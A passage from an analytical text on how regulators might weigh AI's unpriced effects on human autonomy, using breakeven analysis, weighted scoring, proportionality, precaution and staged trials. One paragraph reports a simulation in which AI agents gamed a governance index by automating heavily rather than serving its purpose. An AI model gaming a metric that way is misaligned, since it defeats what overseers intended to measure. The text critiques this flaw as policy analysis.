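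The extended formula is easy to abuse, because with a long enough period and steep enough growth, almost any rule can pass on a first-year loss of a few cents. The growth rate therefore needs separate evidence, such as a yearly test in which loan officers judge old files without the model. The result also depends on when the growth stops. If the loss levelled off after ten years, the first-year threshold over 30 years at a 3 percent discount rate would rise from 45 to 76 cents. An agency should also state the breakeven value for the final year, because a regulator who is comfortable with 45 cents in the first year may hesitate over $13.52 in the last.

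### Choosing the denominator

Breakeven analysis has a serious weakness when a harm is spread over millions of people, because dividing a rule's cost by so many people makes almost any threshold look easy to pass. The $21 per Californian is less than six cents a day. A rule costing $10 billion would come to $253 per resident, or 69 cents a day, which its supporters could still describe as small.

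Sunstein calls this micro-disaggregation and criticises the disability analysis for it. Someone who uses a toilet at work twice a day for 300 days makes 600 visits a year, so at $2.20 a visit the extra space has to be worth $1,320 a year to them. Whether it is worth that much is a much harder question than whether it is worth $2.20 a visit. Sunstein also warns that a rule costing each American $3 a day would be very expensive, but the small daily figure led him to underestimate the total by a factor of about a hundred. His draft puts it at over $3 billion a year, when it is about $350 billion.

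Farber shows that the same trick works for pollution. Most people might agree to pay the price of one cigarette, about 25 cents, to keep a gallon of pollutant out of a lake. If ten factories each discharge 12,000 gallons a day, that agreement implies spending about $11 million a year on one lake.

Opponents of a rule can also use division to support their case. The AI assistant for loan officers brings a net gain of $185 million a year, which is $9.25 per loan applicant, or less than three cents a day. Divided among the 50,000 loan officers who use it, the same gain is $3,700 each. California's $835 million cost is $21 per resident but about $27,300 per firm covered. An official will probably reject the rule if shown the cost per firm and the benefit per resident, and approve it if shown the reverse.

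The arithmetic is sound, because asking whether a right is worth $6 to each of 20 million people is the same as asking whether it is worth $120 million in total. The result is wrong when the denominator includes people who gain nothing, or when the value per person is too small for anyone to judge. Surveys are little help with very small values. Farber cites Sunstein's own complaint that people offer about the same amount to solve an environmental problem whatever its size. If people would offer $5 for nearly any good cause, every rule with a $4 threshold would pass, and a hundred such rules would cost each person $400 a year.

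The most defensible denominator is the number of people whose control the rule would change in a year, compared with the baseline. For California's rules, that is the number of people who would otherwise face a covered decision with no way to refuse it, rather than all residents. Nobody has estimated this number. If it were ten million, the first-year threshold for the 2024 proposal would be about $84 per person. If only one million people would use the right and it had no value to anyone else, the threshold would be $835 per person.

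People who never use a right may still value having it, so the analyst should count them separately. In the loan example, two million applicants ask for a person and 18 million don't. The right breaks even when:

(2 million × value to a user) + (18 million × value to a non-user) = $120 million

If non-users place no value on the right, its breakeven value is $60 per user. That falls to $51 if the right is worth $1 to each non-user, and to $33 if it is worth $3. A regulator can then ask users and non-users separately what the right is worth to them, instead of asking about an average across all applicants, a tenth of whom are users.

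Dividing a rule's cost by the whole population is reasonable when everyone shares the benefit, as with joint control over institutions. The Department of Justice calculated that four of its disability requirements would each break even if the average American valued the existence of better access at 2 to 7 cents a year. Sunstein objects that the agency should have counted what access is worth to disabled people, and perhaps to their friends and families. That seems right for accessible toilets, which particular people use. It is less convincing for a supervisor's power to change the criteria in lenders' models, which protects borrowers and non-borrowers alike. If that power cost $30 million a year in a country of 300 million people, ten cents per person would be a fair way to state the threshold, provided the agency also reported the $30 million total and could say how much control the money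 would buy.

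## Weighing effects that have no price

Even with a breakeven threshold, somebody has to decide whether the unpriced effect is worth that much. Officials often rely on their own judgement, but they can also score the options against each other or treat some interests as rights that ordinary savings can't override.

### Judgement in the rear-camera rule

In 2002 a father backing his car into the driveway ran over and killed his two-year-old son. Five years later Congress told the US Department of Transportation to improve drivers' view of the area behind their cars. The law did not say how to weigh safety against cost. Sunstein (2019), in *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, says it gave the department almost unlimited discretion.

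The department's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued a rule in 2014 that in practice required a camera in every new car. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014), the rule would cost $546 million to $620 million a year and have priced benefits of $265 million to $396 million. These figures cover the 27 percent of new vehicles that NHTSA expected to lack a camera in 2018 without the rule. Cameras in those vehicles would prevent 13 to 15 deaths and more than 1,100 injuries a year.

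NHTSA gave four reasons for going ahead that it had not priced:

- Many drivers in these accidents kill their own children, and the standard value of preventing a death doesn't fully reflect what that does to a parent.
- People may value a young child's life at more than the standard figure, which was about $9 million.
- Children, disabled people and the elderly can't easily protect themselves from a reversing car, so fairness favours protecting them.
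- Cameras make parking easier.

The first three reasons overlap, because the death of a two-year-old under a parent's car counts towards all of them. NHTSA had also already included that death in the priced benefits at the standard value. Each reason may describe a real additional loss, but listing them separately makes the total look larger than it is.

A break-even calculation would have helped. Young children made up 37 percent of the deaths, so the rule would save about five of them a year. In NHTSA's main estimate, costs exceeded priced benefits by $202 million to $281 million. To close that gap through those five lives alone, each would have to be valued at roughly $50 million to $65 million. But the gap is only $47 to $65 for each of the 4.3 million vehicles that would otherwise lack a camera, and easier parking over the life of a car might well be worth that.

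NHTSA's 2010 proposal had included a threshold of this kind, $65 to $79 per vehicle. Sunstein finds it "surprising and disappointing" that the final rule contained no breakeven analysis and no statement that the benefits justified the costs. In *Regulation Review*, the think tank American Action Forum called the balance of priced costs and benefits "upside-down".

NHTSA had limited discretion, though, because it believed that Congress had required it to act even if the priced costs were higher than the priced benefits. It also had good evidence for choosing cameras over cheaper devices. In its tests, drivers with extra mirrors failed to avoid obstacles, and drivers with sensors generally ignored the warning or paused briefly and kept reversing. Cameras cost $15.9 million to $26.3 million for each life saved (counting injuries as fractions of a life), compared with $44.6 million to $94.1 million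 for sensors. The law and the tests explain why NHTSA acted and why it chose cameras, but they don't show that the cameras were worth the money.

Later evidence suggests that they were. In a 2019 survey by Sunstein, about 56 percent of consumers would have demanded at least $300 to buy a car without a camera. Fewer than 6 percent would have accepted $50 or less, and almost all of them had no camera in their own car. Asking people what they would accept tends to produce high figures, and Sunstein was assessing a decision he had encouraged while he ran OIRA. Still, the answers are so far above the cost of a camera, usually under $50, that the rule probably passed a cost-benefit test. Its largest unpriced benefit may have been convenience to drivers, which NHTSA mentioned last and most briefly, so the agency seems to have made a good decision without knowing which of its reasons justified it.

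A regulator considering the right to human review of loan decisions would usually have less to guide it, because no law would require it to act and control cannot be measured on a test track. The quality of its written reasons would therefore matter more.

### Describing dignity precisely

In *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis*, the legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky argues that agencies should describe dignity in words, in much more detail than they do now. Bayefsky opposes pricing it partly because people rarely get dignity on its own. When the Department of Justice calculated that accessible toilets had to be worth five cents a visit to break even, the five cents covered safety and independence as well as freedom from humiliation. Evidence that people would pay ten cents would not have shown what dignity alone was worth to them.

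She also argues that putting a price on dignity conceals what people lose when a regulator decides that it costs too much. Unlike a shopper who pays for a coffee and owes nothing more, a regulator who rejects human review to save $120 million still leaves applicants with less control. Bayefsky thinks the decision should acknowledge this "moral remainder". Recording it is also useful in practice, because if reviews become cheaper in ten years, the next regulator can see what the earlier decision gave up.

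Most agencies describe effects that have no price too vaguely for anyone to weigh them. *Dignity and difference* (2014), a blog post with long extracts from Bayefsky's article, gives her example of an analysis of toxic air pollution that mentioned "loss of dignity and personal control" before death. The analysis did not explain what these losses consisted of, so nobody could judge how serious they were or whether the rule would prevent them.

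Bayefsky's later work divides dignity into respect for a person's status, freedom from other people's arbitrary will, and control over how one presents oneself, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Professor Bayefsky Discusses New Book*. The last two would help the loan regulator. An applicant who can't contest a refusal depends on a lender that doesn't have to justify itself, and one who can't explain an irregular income has no control over how the lender sees him. Telling applicants that a model decided does almost nothing about either problem. An appeal helps refused applicants, and the full right also helps those who want to explain their circumstances before the decision. In these terms, the regulator can rank the three designs by how much they protect applicants. California's description of its rules on automated decisions gave no such ranking.

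Eric Posner, co-author of the study of 106 federal rules, worries that officials could use dignity to defend almost anything. In *Dignity as a Value in Cost-Benefit Analysis by Rachel Bayefsky*, he imagines the EPA arguing that all pollution sends people to hospital, where medical procedures violate their dignity. He writes that little would be left of cost-benefit analysis if agencies could argue this way. He also suspects that dignity can sometimes be priced.

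Bayefsky answers that a detailed description is as definite as the subject allows, and is better than an exact figure for the wrong thing. This is a persuasive reason to prefer words to a bad price. But an official still couldn't tell from a description whether $120 million is too much to spend, and the EPA could still describe hospital procedures in great detail. A paragraph on dignity should not affect the decision if it would fit unchanged into the assessment of an unrelated rule. This simple check would catch many weak arguments. *Social Justice Conflicts in Public Law* proposes a stricter approach, in which Congress, the president and agencies would adopt explicit principles of justice and apply them consistently, making it hard for an agency to invoke dignity for one rule and ignore it for the next.

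### Scores and weights

Multi-criteria analysis requires officials to state how much each consideration matters. They usually score each option from 0 to 100 on every criterion. In the simplest version, they multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add the results to get the option's total.

Suppose a regulator compares unrestricted use of lending models with use subject to a right to human review. It gives unrestricted use 100 for productivity and 20 for autonomy, and gives the right to review 70 and 80. If autonomy's weight is w and productivity's is 1 − w, the totals are:

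Unrestricted use: 100(1 − w) + 20w = 100 − 80w

Right to human review: 70(1 − w) + 80w = 70 + 10w

The totals are equal when 90w = 30, so the ranking flips when autonomy's weight passes one third.

| Autonomy's weight | Unrestricted use | Right to human review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84 | 72 |
| 33.3% | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 |

A sensible weight for autonomy depends on how much the options differ in protecting it, as well as on how important it is in general. Almost everyone would call autonomy very important, even if the two options protected it almost equally well. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes a method called swing weighting that takes both into account. Officials and experts consider the difference between the worst and best performance on each criterion, and weight the criterion by how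 much that difference matters.

The weights therefore depend on the ends of the scale. Suppose the regulator rescored the two options so that the worse one on each criterion got 0 and the better one got 100. Unrestricted use would score 100 for productivity and 0 for autonomy, the right to review would score the reverse, and the ranking would flip at an autonomy weight of one half instead of one third. The options are the same, but autonomy's scale now covers only the gap between them. If an official kept the weight at one third, the options would no longer tie, and unrestricted use would win by 67 points to 33.

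Swing weighting also shows that the method implicitly puts a price on autonomy. If the 30-point difference in productivity stands for the $120 million cost of reviews, each productivity point is worth $4 million. At the tipping point, productivity has twice the weight of autonomy, so an autonomy point is worth $2 million. The 60-point gain in autonomy is then worth $120 million, or $6 per applicant, which is the breakeven value. A regulator who gives autonomy a weight of 40 percent is in effect valuing the right at $8 per applicant.

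Every method needs weights, and a total of priced effects gives autonomy a weight of zero without anyone having to defend that choice. This is the best defence against the fair complaint that somebody made up the weights. Officials can also publish the weight at which the ranking flips, so that readers can see whether their disagreement about the exact weight matters. If the ranking flips at 40 percent and nobody on a panel would give autonomy less than that, the members don't need to agree on a figure. Silverman wants the public to settle values like these through democratic deliberation, including inside regulatory agencies. A panel of borrowers, loan officers and taxpayers could set the weights before seeing the totals, which would make it harder to work backwards from a preferred answer.

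Double counting is harder to spot. A regulator might score control, dignity and trust separately and give each a weight of 15 percent, with 55 percent for productivity. If all three scores reflect whether applicants can reach a loan officer, autonomy has a total weight of 45 percent and the right to review wins, even though none of the three weights is close to one third. Businesses could do the same by dividing productivity into cost, speed and innovation. For each pair of criteria, the analyst should ask whether an option could plausibly do well on one and badly on the other. If it couldn't, the two should probably be a single criterion.

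The scores also need evidence. A regulator could tie the autonomy score to one of the indicators described earlier, such as the number of deliberately wrong model scores that loan officers catch.

### Multiplying scores and setting minimums

When an analyst adds weighted scores, a high score on one criterion can make up for any failure on another. Suppose autonomy's weight is 25 percent and a new version of unrestricted use gives applicants no explanation and no way to complain, so its autonomy score falls to zero. Its total score is still 75, compared with 72.5 for the right to human review.

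The analyst can prevent this by raising each score to the power of its weight and multiplying the results, so that an option that scores zero on any criterion gets a total of zero.

| Option | Scores (productivity, autonomy) | Added total | Multiplied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted use | 100, 20 | 80 | 66.9 |
| Unrestricted use, no explanation or complaint | 100, 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Right to human review | 70, 80 | 72.5 | 72.4 |

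With multiplication, autonomy needs a weight of only about 20 percent for the right to review to also beat the original version of unrestricted use. The method also limits claims made for autonomy, because a ban that destroyed all the productivity gains would score zero too.

But multiplication makes the results very sensitive to what counts as zero. If the analyst defined zero autonomy as something far worse, such as a lender that could take money from applicants' accounts at will, the scores of 20 and 80 might become 60 and 90. The weight at which the ranking flips would rise from about 20 to 47 percent. An analyst who multiplies should therefore describe the zero point in words and defend it as carefully as the weights.

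Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes an index for governing AI that multiplies scores for people's agency, their wellbeing and economic stability. The index is meant to warn governments before automation destabilises an economy. Kandasamy tested it in a simulation in which AI agents learned to raise the index. The agents did so through a lot of automation and little redistribution of income, which defeated the index's purpose. The product falls to zero if any score does, but a very high score can still make up for one that is merely poor. Kandasamy concludes that the index needs a separately enforced minimum for redistribution. The simulation is a simplified economy, so it is weak evidence of what real governments would do, but the flaw comes from the arithmetic and would affect an index of autonomy as well.

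Setting a minimum level is simpler. The regulator rejects every option that scores below, say, 30 on autonomy and picks the best of the rest. Unrestricted use scores 20, so the regulator rejects it however much it saves.

Minimums are particularly useful against gradual losses. In the earlier example, where each review removed a fifth of the remaining human decisions, a minimum share of 50 percent would have blocked the fourth change, which cut the share from 51 to 41 percent.

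Critics could object that a minimum of 30 is arbitrary and that an option scoring 29 is hardly worse than one scoring 31. The regulator can partly answer this by defining the minimum as a set of conditions. California did something similar with its three conditions for human involvement in a decision. People can dispute the choice of conditions, but each has a reason behind it. The regulator should also check which options the minimum rules out. If it sets demanding minimums for privacy, safety, competition and autonomy, it may find that no option meets them all, and it will have to decide which to relax. Once the autonomy minimum has ruled out an option, giving autonomy more weight among the remaining options for the same reason would count the concern twice.

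### Proportionality in European courts

European courts often have to weigh a right against a public aim without pricing either. Under the proportionality test, a court asks whether a measure that limits a right has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, and whether a less intrusive measure would work as well. If the measure passes these steps, the court asks whether the benefit is important enough to justify the limit on the right.

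A court in The Hague applied this kind of reasoning in 2020 to SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government databases to identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the system without needing to put a monetary value on privacy. They found that the law behind it did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting people's privacy, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked.

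Regulators can answer the question about less intrusive measures without assigning weights. Suppose lenders refuse to explain any decision because explanations might help fraudsters. If withholding only a few details would prevent as much fraud, the complete refusal is more intrusive than necessary, whatever explanations are worth.

Courts need weights only for the final question. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy expressed it as a formula:

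W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line covers the right and the bottom line covers the competing aim. I₁ is how seriously the measure interferes with the right, and I₂ is how much the aim would suffer without the measure. Alexy rates both as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). A is the general importance of each principle, which is often equal and cancels out. R is the reliability of the evidence, rated 1, ½ or ¼. The right takes priority if W is more than 1, and the aim does if W is less than 1. If W is exactly 1, the legislature may decide either way.

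Suppose a law lets lenders refuse mortgages based solely on a model's output, with no appeal. If the interference is serious, the savings are moderately important and the evidence for both is reliable, W is 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and the right prevails. If the law covers only small changes to credit-card limits, the interference is light, so W is 1 ÷ 2 and the savings prevail. The formula therefore supports protecting mortgage applicants without requiring a loan officer for every trivial decision.

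The numbers on the scale can be criticized as arbitrary. If the evidence that mortgage applicants lose control were only half as reliable, W would be (4 × ½) ÷ 2 = 1, a tie. With the same evidence on a scale of 1, 2 and 3, W would be (3 × ½) ÷ 2 = 0.75, and the applicants would lose. Alexy's defenders can reply that the formula shows the structure of a legal argument and does not replace it. A judge has to give reasons for calling an interference serious, and a higher court can reject them. This reply is good when the result is clear on any reasonable scale, but weak in cases as close as this one.

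A judge could also count the same concern twice, for example by giving dignity a high general importance because violations of it tend to be serious, and then rating the violation in the case as serious too. This is less likely if the judge settles the general importance of each principle before looking at the facts.

Proportionality is less useful for diffuse harms, because Alexy's formula has no term for the number of people affected. If a court rates the interference for a typical applicant but lenders' savings for the whole country, it counts 20 million light losses as one. A court could correct this by rating both sides for society as a whole. It would still struggle with loan officers' declining skill, which is hard to describe as an interference with anyone's right.

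The test also protects businesses. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes the freedom to conduct a business, so a lender could challenge a duty to provide human review if it was expensive and did little for applicants. A regulator in Europe that uses autonomy to justify a rule may therefore have to show that the rule is proportionate.

### Rights that yield only to large benefits

Some philosophers think a right should prevail over ordinary gains but give way when enough is at stake. This view, called threshold deontology, differs from weighing because benefits below the threshold have no weight against the right, and from a strict minimum because a large enough benefit can override the right.

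A legislature could, for instance, let applicants contest any automated refusal unless suspending this right would prevent losses of at least $1 billion a year. Lenders could not end the right by showing that it cost them $120 million. But if criminals began flooding lenders with AI-written appeals that threatened losses of $3 billion, the regulator could suspend the right until lenders could defend against them.

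No argument can show that the threshold should be exactly $1 billion rather than $900 million, but a legislature can have good reasons for a range and still need to pick a number within it, as it does with speed limits. Fixing the threshold in advance also makes it harder for officials to trade the right away a little at a time. But the threshold does imply a kind of price, because a country that accepts costs of up to $1 billion to protect 20 million applicants is willing to spend up to $50 on each.

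Analysts also have to avoid counting the protected interest twice. If they have already deducted $40 million from the cost of the right for mistaken refusals that loan officers correct, the legislature shouldn't also cite those corrections as a reason to set a higher threshold.

A harder problem is whether small benefits to many people can add up to the threshold. If they can, saving each of 100 million bank customers $10 a year would justify taking away a family's right to contest the loss of its home. Some philosophers avoid this result by ignoring benefits that are trivial compared with what the right-holder would lose. That seems right in the family's case. But a regulator who accepts this principle can't add up millions of equally trivial losses of control and weigh the total against someone's serious loss, such as a small lender's bankruptcy.

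## Precaution, irreversible loss and the value of waiting

If a legislature lets a right give way when more than $1 billion a year is at stake, somebody has to be able to estimate the losses on both sides. It may be years before anyone can do that for a new AI tool. Meanwhile, a regulator can restrict the tool, allow it until somebody proves harm, or try to learn more before deciding.

### Weak precaution, strong precaution and maximin

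The precautionary principle is a family of principles about harms that are possible but unproven. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) counts more than 20 definitions, which differ mainly in who has to prove what.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rules out one reason for inaction but does not require governments to act. Applied to loans, it would mean that lenders could not block a right to human review merely because nobody has proved that loan officers lose skill.

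The regulator would still have to show that the right was cost-effective. Kaivanto points out that this can mean either that a measure's benefits exceed its costs or that it reaches a given goal cheaply. On the first reading, the lack of a price for autonomy is as much of a problem as before. On the second, the regulator could set a goal, such as letting every refused applicant speak to someone who can change the decision, and choose the cheapest way to reach it, but it would have to defend the goal on other grounds.

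**Strong** precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment. They did not require the harm to be serious or mention cost. Under this standard, a lender would have to show that its model was safe for applicants' autonomy before using it. Kaivanto also describes a "super-strong" version, which blocks an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur. No lender could meet that standard, which is higher than the one criminal courts use. Even the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which found no significant loss of skill, could not rule out a loss.

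**Maximin** is a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. If the worst outcome of automated lending is that the public permanently loses control over who gets credit, and the worst outcome of a ban is slow and expensive loans, maximin favours the ban even if the chance of losing control is one in a million. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule made sense only under unusual conditions: people can't estimate the probabilities, they care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could have unacceptable outcomes. Loan rules rarely meet these conditions, because borrowers care about cheaper credit. Decisions that risk losing the power to correct institutions come closer to meeting them.

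European officials apply a version of the precautionary principle that falls between the weak and strong ones. Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), they must first identify a possible harmful effect, evaluate the science as fully as they can, and state what remains uncertain. Any measure must be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier ones. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, and may not aim for zero risk. A precautionary response can be funding research, warning the public or deciding to do nothing. Who bears the burden of proof depends on the case. EU law puts it on the makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives, who need approval before selling their products.

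The European Commission also told officials to consider harms that appear only after ten or twenty years, because delayed effects are hard to prove in time. A gradual loss of skill fits that description well. But the Commission was writing about the environment and health. The EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, adds consumer policy, which might cover borrowers. A regulator who invoked the principle to protect autonomy would still be arguing by analogy.

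The requirement to identify an effect would still help screen out vague claims. Researchers can evaluate whether loan officers who use the model for two years miss more errors in files, but they can't evaluate a claim as broad as "AI threatens human autonomy", which shouldn't trigger precautions by itself.

### The objection that precaution forbids everything

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects strong precaution because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids them all. Automated lending may reduce applicants' control, but a ban may leave them with a prejudiced loan officer, or take away the AI assistant that lets a blind borrower read a contract in private. If anyone who proposes a change must first prove that it won't harm autonomy, neither the lender nor the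 regulator can act.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and miss others. They feel losses more strongly than forgone gains, worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation. They also tend to believe that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. In lending, the equivalent mistake would be to assume that human decisions are fair unless a machine interferes.

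This argument is convincing against applying strong precaution to every risk at once, but less convincing against putting the burden of proof on one party for one kind of action. Medicines regulators routinely do the latter and still approve many drugs. Delaying a useful drug harms the patients waiting for it, so the arrangement is worth having only where wrongly approving something tends to be worse than wrongly delaying it.

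Defenders can also limit the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. It then gives guidance again, because most options carry no such risk. Lenders that pay $120 million a year for human reviews, for example, suffer neither a catastrophe nor an irreversible loss. The limited principle fails to give guidance only if both options could end in disaster, for instance if restricting AI research might delay a cure for a disease that kills millions. A regulator would then have to compare probabilities.

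The limited version depends heavily on what counts as irreversible. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) complains that the idea is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. For example, an applicant whom a lender wrongly refused can't recover the lost time.

### Which losses of autonomy people could undo

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree. It depends on how far an effect would fade if people stopped causing it, and how far they could undo it if they tried. Losses of autonomy vary a lot in both respects.

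| Loss | Would it fade if AI use stopped? | Could people restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of experienced staff | Probably, at least in part | Yes, with practice |
| Skill that new staff never learned | No | Yes, while somebody can still teach it |
| Loan departments that lenders closed | No | Yes, with money and a few years |
| Dependence on a few vendors | Hardly | Only if firms and supervisors act together |
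| The public's power to correct institutions | No | Perhaps not |

A skill becomes harder to restore as the people who have it leave. If 7 percent of a bank's loan officers who learned the job without AI leave each year, about 48 percent remain after ten years and 23 percent after twenty. The bank could retrain its staff fairly easily in year three. By year twenty it might have to reconstruct the training from old manuals, even though the loss in any single year was small.

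A lender that closed its review department can rebuild it, but that helps only future applicants. Applicants refused in the meantime had no one to hear their case, and some may have lost a home. An assessment should therefore report both whether a service can be restored and whether people could be permanently harmed while it is gone.

Dependence built into institutions is the worst case because no institution can undo it alone. A bank that went back to loan officers would have higher costs than its rivals, so it would probably wait for a law that bound them all. The supervisors who drafted that law might never have seen lending work without the vendors' models, and the vendors would lobby against the law. If the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear came about, a regulator couldn't plan to correct the loss later, because the power to correct it would be lost too.

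### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out how irreversibility should change a cost-benefit analysis, using the example of a proposal to develop wild land. Building on the land destroys the wilderness permanently, but a government that preserves it can still allow building later. Preservation therefore has extra value if people will know more by then about what the wilderness is worth. Economists call this quasi-option value. Even a regulator who is indifferent to risk and cares only about average outcomes should count it.

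Suppose an AI tool would bring gains of 100 in each of two periods, but has a 30 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of autonomy worth 500. The loss is the same whether people start using the tool in the first period or the second. Without discounting, the regulator's options are worth:

Allow the tool now: 100 + 100 − (0.3 × 500) = 50

Wait, learn the truth, and allow it only if it is harmless: 0.7 × 100 = 70

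Wait and learn nothing: 0

The last value is zero because allowing the tool in the second period would bring a gain of 100 but an expected loss of 150, so the regulator would never allow it. In an ordinary analysis, the regulator compares allowing the tool (50) with banning it (0) and approves it. Waiting to learn is better than either because it avoids an average loss of 150 while giving up average gains of 130.

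Analysts can easily overstate this advantage. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning to somebody who has already decided to preserve. In this example it is 70, the difference between the value of waiting with new information and without it. The net gain from waiting is only 20, because the regulator could have had 50 by allowing the tool at once.

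With the other numbers unchanged, waiting to learn is better than immediate use if the chance of harm is above 25 percent, but an ordinary analysis rejects the tool only above 40 percent. If the chance is between those two figures, a regulator that considers only approval or rejection will approve a tool it should have studied first.

A regulator that cannot put a price on autonomy can use breakeven analysis to calculate how large the loss would have to be to justify a restriction. At a 30 percent chance of harm, a permanent ban is better than immediate use only if the loss is worth more than 667, while waiting to learn is better than immediate use if the loss is worth more than 433. The prospect of better evidence therefore reduces the loss needed to justify a delay by about a third, but does not change the loss needed to justify a ban.

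Waiting helps only if regulators can learn something in the meantime, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, points out. In the example, if a study had a 60 percent chance of revealing the truth and otherwise revealed nothing, waiting would be worth 42, less than allowing the tool now. Waiting is the better choice only if that chance exceeds 71 percent. A regulator that asks for more time therefore has a weak argument unless it says which study it is waiting for, when the results will arrive, and which result would change its mind.

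### Moratoriums, trials and staged release

Under a moratorium, nobody may use the tool for a set period. Regulators can still learn about its effects from laboratory experiments, and a small country can watch what happens in a larger one that allows the tool. But the Polish and Norwegian researchers could study doctors' skills only because hospitals were using the software. If every country waits for another to go first, none of them will get this kind of evidence.

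*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that faster adoption is generally better when regulators learn about harms from real-world use. Reversibility matters a great deal here. If the loss in the example were 250 per period but stopped when people stopped using the tool, allowing the tool now and withdrawing it once the harm appeared would be worth 95, compared with 70 from waiting.

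But the regulator has to be able to withdraw the tool. By the time the harm is clear, lenders may have dismissed their loan officers and voters may like instant loans. If the regulator could never withdraw a harmful tool, immediate use would be worth 50 again. Immediate use beats waiting only if the chance of withdrawal is above about 44 percent. A regulator that has rarely withdrawn a popular product should probably treat release as close to irreversible.

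A small trial is usually a better compromise. Suppose a regulator lets 5 percent of users have the tool in the first period, harm is proportional to the number of users, and the regulator withdraws the tool from everyone if it proves harmful. The trial yields gains of 5, minus an expected permanent loss of 7.5, plus the 70 from a better decision in the second period, for a total of 67.5.

| Policy | Value in the example |
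|---|---|
| Allow everybody to use the tool now | 50 |
| Moratorium that teaches nothing | 0 |
| Moratorium with an even chance of revealing the truth | 35 |
| Moratorium that certainly reveals the truth | 70 |
| Trial with 5% of users that reveals the truth | 67.5 |
| Trial with 20% of users that reveals the truth | 60 |
| Trial with 40% of users that reveals the truth | 50 |

The trial is only slightly worse than a moratorium during which regulators happen to learn everything, and far better than one during which they learn nothing. It stops being worthwhile when it must include 40 percent of users to produce an answer.

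A trial to measure skill could be much smaller than that. Suppose loan officers judge 80 percent of old files correctly without AI, and a regulator wants to detect a fall to 76 percent. The trial would need about 1,700 judgements in each of two groups, and more if ability varied a lot between officers. A few hundred of the country's 50,000 loan officers could make these judgements. The harder requirement is time, because the officers would have to use the tool for a year or two before the test.

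A staged release, in which the regulator lets more people use the tool step by step, produces good evidence only if some people are still working without it. The regulator could let lenders adopt the tool in random order, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison group, which the Polish colonoscopy study lacked. Staged release can also hide a gradual loss, because each step may change little. To prevent this, the regulator should compare each stage with the situation before the first, and announce in advance what result would stop the expansion.

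Neither method does much to protect joint control, because a trial with two banks would miss a harm that appears only once most banks depend on the same vendor. The regulator would do better to limit how much of the market may depend on one vendor until banks have shown that they can switch to another.

### A model of limited testing

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse when a government should require such a test. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to everybody in the first period or test it on a limited group, then decides in the second period whether to release or withdraw it. Nobody knows how harmful the algorithm is, but developers are more optimistic than the rest of society. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful it is, but also exposes more people to harm.

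Immediate release is right if a user's gain, minus the expected harm to that user, is at least as large as the expected harm that one more user does to everyone else. Diffuse harms count in this comparison even when each is too small to notice. Suppose, for illustration, that each additional user of an AI tool costs 20 million other people a ten-thousandth of a cent each, or $20 in total. A user who gains $15 would then leave society worse off. The developer has no reason to consider any of that $20 beyond its own tiny share.

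Guerreiro and colleagues find that unregulated developers would do some testing, but would expose too many people and release some harmful products. Making developers pay for the harm afterwards would solve this if they shared the regulator's beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and goes ahead anyway. A tax based on expected harm would have to account for each developer's beliefs, which developers would have an incentive to misreport. A limit on the number of test users, followed by a decision to approve or withdraw the product, works without that information.

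Liability is an even weaker tool for losses of autonomy. A court would struggle to calculate what a vendor owes a borrower who has lost a twenty-millionth of the public's say over lending. Guerreiro and colleagues note that the case for acting before release is stronger when harms are hard to measure and attribute.

They also consider users who overlook harm to themselves, such as people who choose the AI tool that saves the most effort now and neglect its effects on their memory and autonomy. Users who foresaw this harm would pay less for the tool, which would restrain the developer, but those who overlook it pay full price, so the gap between what developers do and what society needs grows. A test therefore has to measure what users can do without the tool, not how satisfied they are.

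If a release can't be reversed, the best policy in the model is simply to allow or forbid it, because the information would come too late. Publishing an AI model's weights is irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. In the loan trial, by contrast, the harm to 5 percent of loan officers might be permanent, but the regulator could still protect the other 95 percent.

The model's main weakness as a guide to policy is that Guerreiro and colleagues judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right to be more optimistic than the regulator, the "optimal" rule keeps a useful tool off the market. Testing reduces their disagreement, but the regulator still decides which tools need a test.

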